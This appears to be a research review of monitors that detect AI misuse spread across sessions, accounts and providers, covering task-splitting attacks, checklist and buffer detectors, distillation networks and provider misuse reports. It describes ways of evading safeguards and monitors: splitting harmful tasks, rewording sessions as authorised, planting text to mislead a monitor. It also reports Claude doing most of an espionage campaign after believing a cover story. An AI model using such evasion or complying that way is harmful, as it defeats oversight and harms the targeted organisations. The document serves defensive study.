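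The average success rate was 18.7% with one request, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions. A run counted as a success if the combined results met at least half of the requirements for the finished task, so some successes were incomplete. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures with separate sessions. This fits Isak and Dressman's explanation that a model recognises a harmful purpose more easily when its context contains the whole task.

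The models included in the average differed widely. Using separate sessions made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol cannot have succeeded at either task, since it met at most two of the eight requirements in the fraud task and none in the weapon task.

Isak and Dressman treat the 11-point difference between one conversation and separate sessions as a measure of the detection gap. More precisely, it shows how much less often the models' own safeguards stop a task when only part of it is in context. The experiment did not test whether a provider's offline monitoring would have flagged the account.

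### A checklist for each user

Summaries of one user's activity can reveal a harmful task spread over many sessions, but a model has to read hundreds of them. Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, instead keeps a short checklist for each user. Experts first list the components that each category of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks which components appear in it, producing a binary vector with a one or zero for each component.

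Magnet joins a user's vectors with a bitwise OR, which puts a 1 in a position if any session has a 1 there:

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ.

Suppose a category has five components and a user's three sessions give

10000 ∨ 01000 ∨ 00010 = 11010.

The user now has three of the five components, although no session produced more than one. Magnet flags a user who has a set fraction of the components in any category, so a 60% threshold would flag this user but an 80% threshold would not. Repeating or reordering the sessions doesn't change the result. A reviewer also learns which components the user has obtained, which is more useful than a risk score alone.

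Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, using Gemini 3.5 Flash and the same list of components for all three. One of the other detectors judged each session separately. The second, the compression detector, selected the 20 messages from a user's history that most resembled the listed attacks and asked the model for a single verdict on them.

The paper gives only percentages and does not report Magnet's precision. Its figures are consistent with a set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases. The counts in the table and Magnet's precision were calculated assuming a set of that size.

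| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 | 3 | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compression | 121 | 7 | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

Using evidence from several sessions clearly helps. Magnet's lead over the compression detector is much less certain, because the two differ by only five attacks and one false alarm.

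Another experiment suggests how much the results vary. The team took 100 attacks and filled the histories with up to 25 copies of the messages from one session. Copies cannot change the result of an OR, yet Magnet's recall ranged from 62% to 73%, presumably because the model did not mark the same components every time. With many copies, the compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%.

The high precision also depends on half of the cases being attacks. Magnet raised six false alarms in 168 harmless cases, a rate of 3.6%. If 100 of a provider's million users were attackers, Magnet would flag 75 of them and about 36,000 innocent people, for a precision of 0.2%. The harmless cases seem to include failed attacks, which are probably harder to classify than ordinary conversations, so the false alarm rate could be lower for a typical user, though it could be much higher for heavy users.

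### Evidence that never expires

Magnet keeps each component permanently. Isak and Dressman's claim that benign sessions "add no bits" is true only if the model never marks a component by mistake and innocent users never produce one.

Suppose that a category has five components and that an innocent session sets each of them with a probability of 1 in 1,000. After n sessions, the chance that a given component is on the user's checklist is

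q = 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If the components are independent, the chance of having at least three of the five is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

| Innocent sessions | A given component | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 300 | 26% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 74% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 99.9% | 77% |

A developer who starts 20 agent sessions every working day reaches 1,000 in ten weeks. By then, Magnet would probably have flagged her at a threshold of three components. Raising the threshold to all five would still flag one in ten such users, and it would miss every attacker who had obtained only four. A real list also has many categories, and obtaining enough components from any one of them triggers a flag.

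The probabilities are invented, and real ones would vary. People whose work overlaps with a category are likely to produce several of its components, so assuming independence may understate the problem for them.

Isak and Dressman do not test how many innocent heavy users Magnet flags. To do so, they would have to run it on long histories that contain no attack. They did add harmless sessions to attackers' histories and found that all three detectors remained fairly stable, but that experiment only shows whether an attacker remains detectable among harmless sessions.

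A provider could let components expire. If only the last 100 sessions counted, the innocent developer would have a 0.7% chance of being over the threshold at any given moment, but the detector would miss misuse spread over more sessions. The provider could also give common components less weight or require evidence that the components belong together, such as the same company's name in a web page and an email. Isak and Dressman leave weighting for future work.

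Magnet has other limits that its designers acknowledge. It can find only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, and it assumes each person uses one account.

### Keeping the most suspicious messages

A monitor can also store a user's messages instead of a checklist. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) test such a monitor on questions designed to be difficult and dangerous. They started with 4,800 machine-written candidates and kept only those that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong, and strong models that don't refuse such questions could answer. Fifty biology questions remained, along with a smaller set on cybersecurity.

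The team wanted to measure misuse uplift, the extra success that someone gains from a strong, guarded model compared with a weak, unguarded one:

uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate with the weak model alone.

GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly. When a weak model split each question into parts, put them to GPT-5 separately and combined the answers, the rate rose to as much as 50.6%. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for part of that rate. Conventional jailbreaks worked slightly better on some other models. Dividing the questions helped most with models that refused nearly all of them when asked directly.

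The parts were also hard to detect one at a time. The team trained Llama Guard on examples of the same kind and measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard reached 0.89 on conventional jailbreaks but only 0.76 on the divided questions. A perfect score may be impossible, because the team labelled every part of a harmful question as harmful, and a student could innocently ask the same thing.

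Their monitor therefore assesses each user's prompts together. It scores every prompt, keeps each user's 30 most suspicious ones in a buffer, and runs a classifier on the buffer whenever a new request arrives. If the classifier labels the user harmful, the system refuses all further requests from that user. A simpler version kept only the most recent prompts, so it lost early evidence as harmless requests accumulated.

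With the buffer, the AUC of the trained Llama Guard rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, while that of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Collecting the prompts evidently helped little unless the model could work out how they fitted together. Brown and colleagues also found that false positives rose considerably when only a small share of a harmful user's requests were harmful.

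This buffer, too, can make heavy users look worse. It contains every prompt from someone who has sent 30, but only the most suspicious 7.5% from someone who has sent 400, with nothing to show how ordinary the rest were. Unlike Magnet's OR, however, the classifier can detect that 30 unusual prompts are unrelated. Giving it the user's total number of prompts as well would be an easy improvement.

### A short memory against the full log

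If a model can read a million tokens, a provider might simply give it everything a user has written. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares this approach with a compressed memory on the CSTM-Bench benchmark. Each of its 54 scenarios concerns an agent with written rules, such as a customer-support agent that must not share passwords. Of these scenarios, 26 are attacks that break the rules over several sessions, 14 are ordinary harmless histories, and 14 are harmless histories that resemble attacks, for instance because a long series of routine approvals precedes one more request.

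Azarafrooz used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge the scenarios from three kinds of input: each session alone, the full log, or a buffer of 50 messages selected from all the sessions. Azarafrooz then repeated the test after another model had reworded suspicious sessions to look legitimate.

| Input | Attacks detected | After rewording | Ordinary histories flagged | Attack-like harmless histories flagged |
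|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer of 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Judging each session alone caught every attack in the original version, but it also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless histories, because one suspicious session was enough to flag a whole history.

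The full log never took up more than 15% of the model's context window, so the missed attacks were not due to text being cut off. Azarafrooz attributes them to harmless material diluting the evidence. After the rewording, the model caught six attacks when reading single sessions that it missed when reading the full log, and it caught five in the full log that it missed in single sessions. Across all three kinds of input, it still missed five of the 26 attacks.

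These results are only a rough guide. Azarafrooz, who works at Intrinsec AI, warns that the sample is too small to establish most of the differences, that the data are synthetic, and that all the models came from Anthropic. CSTM-Bench also covers more than misuse by one customer, since some of its attacks involve several agents or instructions planted by outsiders.

Checking a buffer takes more computation than its short length suggests. New messages change the buffer's order, and a server can reuse stored computations only up to the first change. In the original version of the test, the server could reuse the computations for only 44% of the buffer, on average, from one check to the next.

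Isak and Dressman modelled their compression detector on Azarafrooz's design, but they used 20 messages and chose them differently. Magnet narrowly beat their detector, but because of these differences, we can infer little about how Azarafrooz's version would have done.

### Monitors that follow a growing conversation

A sequential monitor reassesses the whole conversation so far each time a message arrives. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed lightweight monitors like this in 2025, and Pramod and colleagues tested several versions on agents. The table shows recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%, with Gemma 4 26B as the monitoring model.

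| What the monitor judges | Recall, divided tasks | AUC, divided tasks | AUC, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's action, from the current message only | 78% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| The intent of all the tasks so far | 96% | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Context helped with divided tasks whether the monitor judged intent or actions. The last column covers prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The monitor that judged intent was barely better than guessing at detecting these attacks, presumably because the user's own tasks were innocent.

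The monitor that judged intent also tended to flag divided tasks early. Its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the task's completion in only 17% of harmful runs, compared with 43% for the sequential monitor that judged actions. Much of this difference comes from how the flags were scored, since the intent monitor often flagged the user's message immediately before the agent agreed to it. A blocking system would benefit from that warning. But some early flags were for preparatory steps that did no harm, and at least one followed a harmless conversation.

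All these tests used single sessions. *DeepContext* (2026) describes a related monitor that carries forward a compact representation of the user's intent and measures how far an agent has moved from its authorised objective. To use a sequential monitor across sessions, a provider would have to join them into one history, and Azarafrooz's results suggest that evidence can get lost in that history even when all of it fits in the monitor's context.

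### Intent or capability?

Isak and Dressman argue that a monitor should track what a user has obtained separately from what the user says it is for. If a monitor relies on stated intent alone, one convincing story is enough to mislead it.

Azarafrooz argues for looking at intent first, because a request often reveals a plan before anything has happened. He supports this with a result from information theory. Let G be the user's goal, P the prompts, A the resulting actions and L the log of those actions. If each depends only on the one before it, then

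I(G; P) ≥ I(G; A) ≥ I(G; L),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Actions and logs can lose information about the goal that was in the prompts, but they cannot add any.

The inequality correctly describes what a perfect reader could learn, but a real model fell well short of that in Azarafrooz's own experiment. It did better with 50 selected messages than with the full log that contained them. The rewording test also supports Isak and Dressman's concern. The reworded sessions kept their web addresses, file paths and tool names but presented the work as authorised, and the model often treated it as authorised.

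Tracking capability can also fail when dishonest and honest users ask for the same outputs. Brown and colleagues cite people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. These people needed cover letters and answers to interview questions, just as honest applicants do. A checklist of outputs would either miss the fraud or flag every job seeker. It also cannot stop the last component, because Magnet marks a component only after the model has produced it.

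None of these studies compares the two approaches across sessions. Magnet and the compression detector differ in how they store evidence as well as in what they look for. The comparison by Pramod and colleagues is better controlled, because the two sequential monitors used the same model and read the same conversation. Judging actions lowered AUC by 0.008 on divided tasks and raised it by 0.46 on planted instructions. But those actions took place within one session, so the results may not apply to a set of components collected over months.

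Isak and Dressman would keep both signals and let each organisation set its own thresholds. Keeping both makes sense because they are useful at different points. A checklist can flag an account that has collected most of what an attack requires, even if every request came with a plausible reason. A reviewer then needs those reasons, because a company that tests its clients' security may have collected the same components under contract.

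## How is activity linked across many accounts?

If a checklist or buffer is tied to a user ID, a person who opens another account starts with an empty one. To find harm spread over several accounts, a provider has to connect them. It can look for similar requests across all accounts, or for accounts that share a payment card, network address or timing pattern.

The idea of keeping earlier requests to judge new ones comes from work on image classifiers. Someone who wants to fool such a classifier can send it nearly the same picture many times, with tiny changes, until it gives the wrong label. No single picture looks suspicious, but the series does. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, kept a history of each user's recent pictures. They stored each picture as an embedding, so that similar pictures got similar numbers. For a new picture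 x, their detector finds the k most similar pictures in the history and averages the distances to them:

distance(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖, summed over the k nearest earlier pictures,

where E(x) is the embedding of x. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the user. The team set the threshold so that only 0.1% of the pictures in an ordinary stream would trigger it.

In this design the provider cancels an account after a detection, so Chen and colleagues measured success by how many accounts an attacker would need. That works only if each account requires something hard to obtain, such as a valid credit card or phone number. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues later derived upper limits on how much such detectors can catch at a given false-positive rate (*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, 2023). Until then,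 designers had mostly picked the similarity measure and the threshold by trial and error.

### Comparing each request with everyone's traffic

The monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 applies this idea to language models and pools the evidence from all accounts. It handles each new request as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request with its context and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
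2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of d numbers.
3. The system compares this list with the centre of every existing cluster of earlier traffic. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and moves its centre slightly. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster keeps its suspicious requests in a buffer, without duplicates and in order of suspicion.
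5. If the new request scores high, though not high enough for an immediate refusal, or if the cluster's top scores add up to more than a threshold, a second monitor reads the request alongside the most suspicious entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

Suppose the threshold for the sum of a cluster's three highest scores is 1.5, and three accounts each send a request that scores 0.55. The ordinary monitor would let all three requests through, but their scores add up to 1.65, so the second monitor reviews them together. The system also requires several entries above a minimum score, so one alarming request can't trigger a review of the whole cluster.

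The second monitor is a language model instructed to give more weight to suspicious steps that recur in different sessions than to repetition within one session, and to allow defensive or educational work. Each entry has a session number but no payment or network data. The monitor can therefore find sessions that fit together but cannot tell whether one person is behind them. It could refuse an innocent security tester partly because of what strangers asked earlier.

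All this has to happen while the user waits. The cost of one request is

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + q · C,

where O(…) means that the cost grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. The O(1) is the ordinary monitor, whose cost does not depend on how much traffic came before. M is the number of clusters, dM is the work of comparing the request with their centres, and M log M is the work of sorting the results. C is the cost of the second monitor, and q is 1 if the system calls it and 0 if it does not.

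Comparing the request with all N earlier transcripts would take O(dN) operations, where d is the number of values in each embedding, and regrouping all the transcripts would take O(dN²). With d = 1,000, 10,000 clusters and a million transcripts, comparing the request with the cluster centres takes about 10 million multiplications, comparing it with every transcript takes a billion, and regrouping takes about a million billion. Anthropic's Clio can regroup a sample because its output isn't needed immediately.

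### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 cybersecurity attacks, each a single task split among accounts. They hid the attacks among harmless conversations with coding and web agents and repeated the test five times with new harmless traffic. For comparison, they ran the ordinary monitor alone, using the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the same policy.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations refused |
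|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, set to catch more | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary, set to catch as many | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The last two rows best support pooling evidence, since the stateful monitor reached the same recall with fewer than half as many wrongful refusals. But an attack counts as detected if the system refuses any one of its harmful requests, even if that refusal comes near the end, when the attacker may already have most of what the task requires.

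The team therefore also counted the attacker's turns before the first refusal. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the count was 25.4 turns for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that detected 68.3% of the attacks. The paper's claim that the stateful monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier is based on these figures. The paper labels the measure TTD₉₉, which presumably means the 99th percentile. If so, it is a poor guide to a typical attack. It would also depend mainly on how long the missed attacks were, because a missed attack counts at its full length and both monitors missed far more than 1% of attacks.

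The stateful monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. The rest had to wait for the second monitor, so about 100,000 of every 10 million requests would get slow answers.

### From one in a hundred to one in ten thousand

In the example from the start of this reference, one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, but the rarest misuse in the experiment was one in 100. If the false-positive rate stayed at 1.47%, the monitor would refuse 147,000 of 10 million harmless conversations. This rate is about 29 times the rate at which Anthropic's probe-based cascade refused live traffic. The comparison is rough because the two systems are meant to detect different harms, and Brown and colleagues chose a strict policy that forbids even hacking-competition exercises. The instructions to their second monitor include a warning that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

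More harmless traffic also makes the attacks harder to find, presumably because a larger stream contains more legitimate security work that resembles the attacks and falls into the same clusters. According to the paper, the stateful monitor's advantage persists but narrows as the background grows very large. The table does not show this narrowing, since the lead is 6 to 12 percentage points with ten harmless conversations per harmful one and 11 points with a hundred. The experiments stop at that ratio, so the lead at 10,000 to one is unknown.

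A provider could filter conversations by topic before they reach the monitor. Suppose a classifier passes on 1% of the 10 million conversations, including all 1,000 harmful ones. The monitor would then receive 99 harmless conversations for each harmful one, almost exactly the ratio in the experiment, and a rate of 1.47% would produce about 1,500 wrongful refusals. The true number would be higher because the remaining harmless conversations would all be about computer security and look more suspicious than the mixed traffic in the test. The provider could also use the monitor only to flag clusters for staff to review.

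### How red-teaming changed the design

For two months, six red-teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker could not. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs.

Their work exposed two faults. First, a change of vocabulary could scatter the parts of one attack across neighbouring clusters, so none of them filled up quickly. The final version therefore matches each request with a set of related clusters. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in the buffers too long and caused false alarms, so the system now removes duplicates and shows the second monitor only the most suspicious entries.

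People who try to jailbreak a model usually test many variants of the same prompt, and the variants resemble one another even when they come from different user IDs. The red-teaming also showed, unexpectedly, that the monitor flagged these attempts more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Activity within the current conversation improved detection only up to a few thousand tokens.

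In 644 sessions, some red-teamers planted text meant to mislead the second monitor, and the system caught 528 of these sessions (82%). Because the design kept changing, this rate does not describe the final version. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### Networks that copy a model

The largest groups of linked accounts that providers have described belong to companies that copy models. These companies use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude covertly, and it does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese companies get access through proxy services, which resell Claude from networks of fraudulent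 accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 such accounts to the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Other providers have described the same problem. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

Spreading the requests over many accounts makes each account look ordinary. Except for the third row, the figures below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The third row comes from a letter to two US senators, as reported by Kundu in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. The last column is calculated by division.

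| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | about 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million in a day | about 860 |

These averages assume that every account was active throughout. If Anthropic banned some accounts early, the others must have sent more requests than the averages suggest. Still, someone who uses Claude at work could easily send 26 requests a day, so a limit on each account's volume would catch little except the traffic at Alibaba's peak.

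Anthropic linked the accounts by what they had in common. In DeepSeek's case, it found synchronised traffic, identical patterns of use and shared payment methods. It traced other accounts through network addresses and request metadata (the technical information that accompanies a request). Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic checked the timing of the traffic against the company's published product plans. The content of prompts also linked accounts, because hundreds of them together sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

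These links can form chains. If account A shares a card with account B, and B shares a network address with account C, an investigator can examine all three together even though A and C share neither. But colleagues may share a company card, and thousands of students may share a university's network address. One weak link can add many innocent people to the group, so an investigator needs several independent signals before treating the accounts as one operation.

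Correctly linking accounts may still identify only the reseller that runs them. One proxy network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic also reports that Alibaba used two main pools of accounts and moved to the second when Anthropic banned the first. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In a biology case, Anthropic traced an account's logins to proxies that a banned network also used. The account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was writing a grant application for research on poxviruses.

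Anthropic therefore tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of proxy accounts, so that it can act against all of them together. It can also require proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve. This makes new accounts more expensive to obtain, and the 2019 image detector relied on accounts being expensive.

### Making the extra accounts less useful

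A provider can also make using many accounts less useful to an attacker. Distillers particularly want Claude's reasoning, the text the model writes before it answers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes limits on moving this reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier for extraction attempts, and bans and usage caps. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, only the organisation that made the original request can use the stored reasoning. This limit works even if Anthropic never discovers which accounts are linked.

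Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to single requests, 10 million requests could produce up to 10,000 false positives.

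No independent body has audited these results. KultureGeek also points out that Anthropic measures extraction on its own platform, so the drop does not show that the attackers have given up or aren't using other providers. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction is harder to know.

### Ordinary users also look coordinated

A careful operator may leave no shared cards or addresses, so the provider can examine only the requests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compares a whole window of traffic with past normal traffic. The test detected every window that consisted only of extraction requests. When the share of extraction requests varied, it detected an average of 90.5% of windows. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of normal windows.

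The same kind of test did much worse on real conversations. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran it on the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. The threshold was meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, but it gave them in 11.6%. Ordinary accounts also change topic together, for instance when a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts.

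A campaign is therefore visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. Khilar makes the limit precise. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign turns up in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. No test of the requests can then detect the campaign with a probability above

α ÷ π.

If unrelated accounts happen to send the same pattern of requests as a coordinated group in 20% of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can detect the coordinated group at most 5% of the time. A better model cannot raise this limit, because the requests contain nothing that separates the two groups. The worst case is a proxy service that passes on real users' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, because those requests may be statistically identical to everyone else's.

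Less careful campaigns are easier to catch. Khilar's detector looks for accounts whose topics differ from the usual mix in the same direction. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the detector caught campaigns built from public question sets in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier weeks, monitors that examined each account separately had caught essentially none.

However, the detector cannot identify the purpose of coordinated activity. In one experiment, harmless groups running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts triggered an earlier version in about 80% of weeks, as often as real distillation did. Colluding accounts also made up an unrealistically large share of each sample, at 14–50%, whereas 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that reliably caught campaigns with an acceptable false-alarm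 rate.

### Starting from a few known accounts

Finding the rest of a network is much easier than finding its first members. When the earlier version of Khilar's detector raised an alarm, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. A search for similar behaviour that started from 30% of the campaign's accounts recovered 96–100% of the total. That result is optimistic because the search was given the campaign's size and its threshold came from the test data.

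Timing can extend a list in the same way without anyone reading the requests. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) uses only the time when each request arrives and the time when its answer ends. Suppose a program has eight workers that share 40 accounts, and each worker waits for an answer before it sends the next request. At most eight accounts are ever busy, and when one goes idle, another soon takes its place. The paper measures this turn-taking with the ratio

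R = variance of the number of busy accounts ÷ sum of the accounts' own variances.

If each of 40 independent users is busy 20% of the time, each has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the sum is 6.4. The number of busy accounts averages eight but often drops to five or rises to eleven. Because the users are independent, the variance of this number is also 6.4, and R is 1. If eight workers run the 40 accounts instead, the number might only move between seven and eight, which would give a variance of 0.25 and an R of about 0.04.

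When a fifth of a campaign's accounts were already known, ranking accounts by request timing placed the rest well above unrelated accounts within 20 minutes, with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 for several kinds of campaign software. The tests included a live system with 742 accounts and recordings from a commercial service with up to 3,069 accounts. When no accounts were known in advance, a search of the commercial traffic failed to find campaigns that had been inserted into it. Some ways of organising requests also leave no timing pattern.

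Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, and the timing of their activity looked just like a campaign's. Timing can show that accounts run on the same software, but not what the software is for. A provider would have to start with a few accounts that a precise check has identified, use timing to find others, and examine those before banning any of them.

### Work split among providers and open models

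All these methods use a single provider's records. If the second monitor reads only clusters with at least six suspicious entries, and someone splits six entries evenly among three providers, each provider's cluster has two and the monitor reads none of them.

According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu divided its work between different companies' models. Zhipu wrote hacking exercises, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic's records alone would have shown someone grading exercises. In a fraud case, the operator of more than 20 dating apps used Claude to write messages from invented people, another model to suggest replies for hired staff, and a third to make profile pictures. The deception was not visible in any single exchange with Claude.

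Providers can partly close this gap by sharing what they find. In February, Anthropic said that it was passing technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and that other companies' observations had supported some of its attributions. A shared network address can reveal that two providers have the same abusive customer, but it doesn't let them compare the content of every new request with earlier traffic, as the stateful monitor does. To do that across providers, competitors would have to continuously exchange their customers' conversations or embeddings of them.

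Nobody shares records of a model that runs on the user's own computer. Chen and colleagues noted the same limit in 2019, since their detector could not detect an attack prepared entirely on another model. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, had the whole task, sent parts of it to GPT-5.2 and combined the results. The monitor had access only to the parts sent to GPT-5.2. The provider still had a chance to intervene because gpt-oss-120b solved none of the ten hard test tasks by itself. GLM-5, a stronger open-weight model, solved 90% of them without sending any requests to GPT-5.2.

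## What have providers caught, and what do their reports prove?

Human investigators can reconstruct more of an operation than an automatic check can, because they also use public records, tips and other companies' findings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on the misuse their investigators find, and these reports are most of what outsiders know about real misuse.

### From a first signal to a ban

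Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* web page lists six steps in the work of the team that writes the company's reports: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The first signal can come from a detection tool, the staff who enforce the usage policy, a partner organisation or public sources. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic explains how it found nine influence operations, covert campaigns to manipulate public debate. Its detection systems led to two, its investigators' own work to five, and outside tips to two.

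One tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The other came from OpenAI, which had noticed a repeat offender on its own platform. Both operations had used Claude before Anthropic acted against them, so the tips are also evidence that Anthropic's own detection had missed them.

Investigators then read the activity and look for related accounts. In one case, about 70 news websites looked independent but shared one hosting setup. Investigators connected them to one Claude account and traced the operation to a French advertising agency. Anthropic also connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building a military drone swarm, although eight of the accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work. It presumably banned all nine, since it defines disrupting a weapons operation as banning every account it can link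 to the actor.

Attribution, or working out who is behind the activity, was fairly easy for three Iranian propaganda operations because the operators named their institutions in conversation and put official branding on their documents. In another case, someone used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Anthropic has only low confidence that this was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than the security service itself. A provider can ban an account for breaking its usage policy without knowing who is behind it.

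Banning a user from Claude may not end the user's operation. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software for a national surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The ban stopped the consultant's design work, but the system remains in place because it runs on local computers with local models.

Anthropic uses what it learns to improve its classifiers. It also shares technical indicators, which let other providers find and ban accounts on their own platforms.

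### The campaign against about thirty organisations

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and later identified it as espionage. The attackers tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases.

*Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. The attackers convinced Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own.

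Claude's training was therefore the first safeguard to fail, since the model accepted the story. Monitoring caught the campaign only after it had reached victims.

The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic then banned the accounts, notified affected organisations, shared its findings with governments and other companies, and added classifiers. The company was also developing tools for early detection. To judge how well the monitoring worked, a reader would need to know how much time passed between the attackers' first harmful request and the first flag.

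The attackers almost certainly intended to break in, but it is less certain who sent them. Paul, Weiss repeats Anthropic's attribution to a Chinese state-sponsored group, while Anthropic's September 2026 report refers more cautiously to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". The 80 to 90% figure describes how much of the work Claude did, not how many of the decisions it made. In the later cases, Anthropic found that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

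### The operation against about fifty organisations

The September 2026 report describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. Anthropic identified only two of the operators as undergraduates and does not say who led the group, although CyberScoop, a security news site, describes it as "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates".

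The group targeted roughly fifty organisations but probably broke into far fewer. Anthropic gives three examples of what the group obtained: hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company, the ability to change a retailer's live systems, and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

Elsewhere, the report says the group's hands-on efforts targeted only victims in China. Both statements could be true if an automated process retrieved the agency's records without an operator stepping in, but Anthropic does not explain this.

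The group also used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products and confirmed several in its own laboratory. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

Anthropic does not say what first raised suspicion, but it describes activity that its safeguards had let through. The group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions, so each new session could continue the work. Some of its agents kept running while their owners were away. Little of this would show in a single session, but a month of continuously searching for flaws gave Anthropic's monitors many chances to notice the pattern. After banning the accounts, Anthropic added monitoring to find related activity.

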